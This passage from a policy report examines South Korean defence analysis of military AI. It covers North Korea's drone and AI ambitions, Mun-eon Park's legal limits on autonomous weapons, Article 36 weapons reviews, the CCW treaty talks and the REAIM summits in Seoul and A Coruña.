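KIDA's newsletter of 12 May 2025 covered the economic effects of North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, and how to respond to them. North Korea can also learn from Russia's war how to use drones, though the newsletter's title does not mention them.

The Asan Institute, a private think tank in Seoul, says cheap drones shorten the time between detection and attack because they can watch a target continuously and strike as soon as they find it. The institute considers North Korea one of the fastest learners from Russia's war. If it is right, the pressure on decision time that Choi attributes to South Korean AI will come from the North as well.

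North Korea has its own plans for military AI. QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), a repost of a column from The Diplomat, reports that the ruling party's recent congress emphasised AI in the armed forces for the first time. The plan covers every service, including the Strategic Force, which operates the country's missiles. The column warns of an inadvertent nuclear war. Choi's brief deals almost entirely with South Korean AI, so it leaves out the serious possibility that a false alarm in a North Korean system could start the escalation.

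How much AI North Korea can build is less clear. 윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, finds that North Korea is deliberately developing cyber and AI capabilities together, since data from cyber operations can train AI that then improves those operations. The study also finds serious limits, because the country's closed network leaves it short of data and it lacks energy and good hardware. 윤 works at the Korea Institute for National Unification, another state institute, rather than at KIDA.

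### The Korean Journal of Defense Analysis

KIDA's quarterly academic journal, *The Korean Journal of Defense Analysis*, has appeared since 1989. None of the titles of 22 articles from 2025 and 2026 mentions AI. Eighteen of these articles are in two issues from 2025 (37-2 and 37-4) and one from 2026 (38-2), and the archive lists the other four under March 2025. Articles on other subjects may discuss AI in passing, and older issues may differ, but over this period the journal gave far more space to alliances, China and Russia.

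Two of the 2025 articles use computers to study North Korea, though neither is about AI in weapons or command. Jungho Suh and three co-authors applied semantic network analysis to the rhetoric of Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister. This method maps which words occur together, so that researchers can see which themes a speaker connects. Jaehyeon Oh and Moongul Lee proposed a way to calculate a "provocation index" for North Korea from big data.

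If the index measures tension reliably, it could help officers judge when a warning is more likely to be a false alarm. In the launcher example, the value of a warning depended heavily on how likely a real launch was before the software issued it, and officers could use the index to estimate that likelihood. The index would be least reliable for an event with no precedent to learn from, such as a North Korean nuclear attack.

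## Autonomous weapons law and the 2024 Seoul summit

Choi is concerned with how AI might start a war, while Mun-eon Park, who also works at KIDA, studies what the law would allow during one. Park became a military lawyer in 2001 and retired as a colonel in March 2020. He belongs to the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit in 2023. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague that serves as the commission's secretariat, lists KIDA as his current employer.

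Park's 2019 doctoral thesis at Seoul National University dealt with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack their own targets. He was still a serving officer then, so the thesis is not KIDA research. He concluded that these weapons are not illegal in themselves, and that their legality depends on whether armed forces can use them within international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight.

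Six years later, Park (2025) applied this to specific cases in *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations*, which lists circumstances in which forces might use an autonomous weapon and others in which they should not. The British foreign ministry funded the series that included the note, and each expert wrote independently of the commission.

### When Park would allow an autonomous weapon

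Park's main test is human control, which requires that someone be able to follow in real time what the weapon detects and selects, and to stop the attack. He would prohibit, in principle, any "fully" autonomous weapon that rules this out. He is equally critical of "nominal" control, where an operator approves attacks without being able to understand or check them. In his view the machine is then the real killer, which violates human dignity.

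The law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Park thinks AI may do this better than people when the enemy wears uniforms and carries rifles openly. It would have more trouble with a human shield, a soldier who has surrendered, or a civilian who fights only occasionally. States disagree about when a civilian who helps an army with supplies or information becomes a lawful target, and Park does not want software to decide. He would therefore allow autonomous weapons where only enemy combatants are present or where they are easy to tell from civilians, and keep the weapons out of places where the two mix, such as cities under attack.

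Park would let autonomous weapons attack military installations and ammunition, but not power stations or broadcasters that serve both civilians and the army. He would also restrict their use against targets that appear unexpectedly or briefly. The note does not mention Korea, but a North Korean mobile launcher is that kind of target, so his rule would limit autonomy in the part of the three-axis system where speed is most attractive.

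The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Park first published his approach to this rule of proportionality in a Korean law journal in 2019. He would leave the comparison to a machine only where it can be a calculation:

| Military gain | No civilian harm | Damage to civilian property only | Civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
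| Destroying military installations | Yes | Yes, if the gain is clearly greater | No |
| Killing enemy combatants | Yes | Depends on the situation | No |

Park would allow an autonomous drone to destroy twenty ammunition bunkers even if the attack also wrecked an empty civilian garage, because software can compare buildings with buildings. If a night watchman were in the garage, a human commander would have to decide, because no formula can weigh his life against the bunkers.

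Park would also limit the machine's calculation to the direct gain from an attack, because including the attack's value to the whole war could justify almost any number of civilian deaths. For now, he would mostly leave out indirect and long-term harm too, unless it is clear in advance, because software cannot predict it well.

These limits make the calculation easier but less accurate. Park suggests that the number, size and type of destroyed facilities can give an objective economic value, yet a cheap radio mast may matter more to an army than an expensive hangar. Leaving out indirect harm is even riskier, since people may fall ill for months after an attack damages a water supply. His scheme works best for isolated military sites, where the answer is already fairly obvious. Attacking such sites is a modest but probably sensible role for autonomous weapons.

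Park applies existing law to new weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality: The Need for Regulation*, a 2025 law review article, instead examines whether the law itself has to change.

Under Park's strictest practical rule, an autonomous weapon whose communications link is cut by jamming could not use lethal force and could defend itself only by non-lethal means. An uncrewed submarine out of contact could clear mines but not fire torpedoes. This would prevent drones from killing without supervision, but it would also let North Korea disarm them by jamming, and commanders would surely object. Park would never allow AI to decide to use nuclear or biological weapons, even in self-defence.

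Human control also matters for assigning blame. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court makes commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates. Prosecutors must show that the subordinate committed a crime and that the commander had authority and effective control over the subordinate. A machine cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, so this approach may fail. In his thesis, Park also considered charging the commander directly, and proposed stronger criminal liability and more support for victims in case neither approach works.

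### How a legal review works, and why updates upset it

Countries are supposed to catch unlawful weapons before soldiers receive them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which South Korea is a party, requires a legal review of new weapons. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, explains that a state must determine whether a weapon's use would be legal before developing, buying or modifying it. In outline, a review of an AI weapon goes like this:

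1. Reviewers establish what the weapon does, and where and how the forces intend to use it.
2. They check whether any rule bans it outright, as the law bans biological weapons.
3. If not, they ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately, do disproportionate harm to civilians or seriously damage the environment.
4. They consider how the law is likely to develop.
5. They examine the test results for both hardware and software, and whether operators understand the system.
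6. They approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with limits, such as use only at sea.

Park takes the legal questions from the International Court of Justice and the US military's law of war manual. For AI, he mainly adds an emphasis on testing the software, because operators cannot see how a trained model reaches its conclusions. He would apply the same review to AI outside a weapon if its output feeds into one or could otherwise get civilians killed. Some of the command software the ministry wants would probably need this review.

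Reviewers assume that the weapon will stay more or less the same. Suppose they approve a drone that attacks military trucks, provided it mistakes fewer than 2 in every 1,000 civilian trucks for military ones. To show this with 95% confidence, testers must try the drone on about 1,500 varied civilian trucks without a single mistake. Six months later, engineers retrain the software to recognise a new North Korean truck. The drone looks the same and finds the new truck easily. But the truck resembles a common civilian model, and the drone now attacks 20 in every 1,000 civilian trucks. The approval was based on tests of the old software.

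A retrained model is arguably a modified weapon and needs another review, but lawyers could hardly repeat the full process for every system at the monthly pace Shim wants. Engineers could run the truck test automatically after each update and send the lawyers only the versions that fail or that attack new kinds of target. The test would gradually lose its value if engineers kept adjusting the software to pass it, so someone independent would have to supply new examples. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to review, because it would have no finished version to test.

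Park would prohibit autonomous weapons whose software nobody has properly evaluated, but he does not say how large a change should trigger a new review. According to HCSS, he has also written about domestic rules and foreign practice in weapons reviews, and about how the Korean military should prepare for autonomous weapons.

### South Korea and the treaty talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The talks run by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision.

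In September 2024, Just Security listed South Korea, Japan, India, Russia, Britain and the United States among the states that opposed any new legally binding instrument. France and Germany had come to support a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Park's proposals have much the same structure, but he does not call for a treaty, so they don't contradict his government's position.

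South Korea's 2025 submission to the United Nations concerns military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, so it is not a statement of the country's CCW position, although the argument is similar. The government considers it "premature" to set binding rules before states agree on what responsible military AI means, and it does not want regulation to hinder innovation. It favours testing, training, national oversight and exchanges of good practice. It also accepts that people remain responsible for what military AI does and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.

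The government's argument has some merit, since a treaty based on a poor definition could miss the dangerous systems and ban harmless ones. But states can wait indefinitely for a common understanding, and companies and armies will keep building the weapons in the meantime.

States have moved closer to a common understanding, at least on autonomous weapons. By December 2025 the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had provisional consensus on a draft. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that support for negotiations based on this text grew from more than 40 states at the start of the March 2026 session to more than 70 by the end. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair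 said in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The treaty's review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with this text. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the United States and Russia worked to weaken the text. During the last night, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November, the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument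 should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Løvold's account does not mention South Korea, whose position may have changed since 2024. If it has not, the outcome suits Seoul, which remains free to develop these weapons and did not have to block the treaty itself.

No public source links KIDA's analysis to South Korea's position in the CCW or to its UN submission. The submission cites the ministry's data and AI committee, on which KIDA has a seat, but does not cite KIDA itself. The nearest thing to a documented connection is that Park has lectured on autonomous weapons to diplomats and senior officers, which is little evidence that KIDA influenced policy.

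### The Seoul summit and its Blueprint for Action

South Korea has been much more active in promoting voluntary principles. It co-hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023 and held the second in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists that ministry and the Ministry of National Defense as the organisers. The summit's three main panels and 47 smaller sessions covered the effects of military AI on peace, its responsible use and its future governance.

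The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, a declaration of 20 articles. The states supporting it agree that responsible use means obeying international law, holding people accountable, making AI reliable and easier to explain, and keeping an "appropriate" degree of human involvement. They do not define "appropriate", so even a two-second approval might count. Park's conditions are more useful because he asks whether the operator understands the information, has time to review it and can still stop the attack.

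On nuclear weapons, the states agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). They also said that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to Song's *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*. South Korea's 2025 UN submission was more detailed, calling for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this principle to the software that warns a leader of an attack. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and North Korea has not made the same promise. The principle also does not apply to a conventional strike on North Korean launchers, where Choi sees much of the danger.

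Sixty-one countries endorsed the Blueprint. About 30 others at the summit did not, including China, India and Israel. The hosts had left Russia off the invitation list because of its invasion of Ukraine. China declined even though it had endorsed the Hague summit's Call to Action and belonged to the group of 35 countries that negotiated the Blueprint in advance. The Asia Pacific Foundation suggests that China prefers to set rules through the UN and does not want to fall behind the United States in military AI.

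Supporters can point out that the CCW talks had covered only autonomous weapons, whereas the REAIM summits also cover decision-support software and nuclear command. The process also reached countries that had not signed, because the hosts planned to follow the summit with a resolution in the UN General Assembly, whose members include Russia and the states that distrust rules made outside the UN. The Assembly passed a resolution on military AI later that year, and South Korea wrote its 2025 submission in response. No treaty covering all these subjects was available in 2024, so the realistic alternative was no agreement.

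Critics object that the Blueprint has no inspections, deadlines or penalties, and that a government can endorse it without cancelling or changing any weapon. Some of the countries whose weapons most worry the endorsing governments did not endorse it.

The Blueprint was useful mainly because it got governments to discuss AI that no treaty talks covered. It will affect how wars are fought only if governments turn "appropriate" human involvement into orders, test requirements and reviews that can stop a programme. GC REAIM moved in that direction in September 2025, when its final report, *Responsible by Design*, recommended building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development.

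### What KIDA did around the summit

None of the official accounts describes KIDA as having a role in the summit. Song, a professor at the academy that trains South Korea's diplomats, writes that the foreign and defence ministries worked together throughout the preparations. According to the foreign ministry's *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), the ministry's preparatory team, led by Ambassador Lee Won Ik, briefed diplomats from around 90 countries in August 2024.

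The public record does include other institutes. *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, describes the two ministers watching a robot explore by itself at ADD's booths. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), says it has advised successive host governments. There is no comparable public record of a KIDA session, speaker or preparatory study.

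KIDA may still have helped. In their summaries, the ministries did not name the speakers at the 47 smaller sessions, and KIDA could have advised them privately. But its usual closeness to the ministry is not evidence that it worked on this event.

GC REAIM held its own meetings at the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry on 11 and 12 September. HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea* has a heading for a local partner on each day, but its text does not name one. KIDA may have been a partner and Park may have attended, but neither is documented.

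The only documented link between KIDA and the REAIM process is therefore a personal one, Park's place among the experts. Parts of *Responsible by Design* draw on the experts' notes, but the commissioners take sole responsibility for its conclusions and do not attribute them to the experts' employers.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Support for the summits has since fallen. At the third one, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document at first, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The signatories committed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed.

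Neither China nor the United States signed the joint declaration on military use of AI. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitant. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, considered it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

More countries joined afterwards. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45, including South Korea. South Korea has thus backed all three summits, which fits its preference for voluntary principles over a treaty. But the United States, its most important ally, endorsed only the first two documents. The A Coruña principles will therefore guide AI in the allies' combined command only if the two governments agree on them separately.
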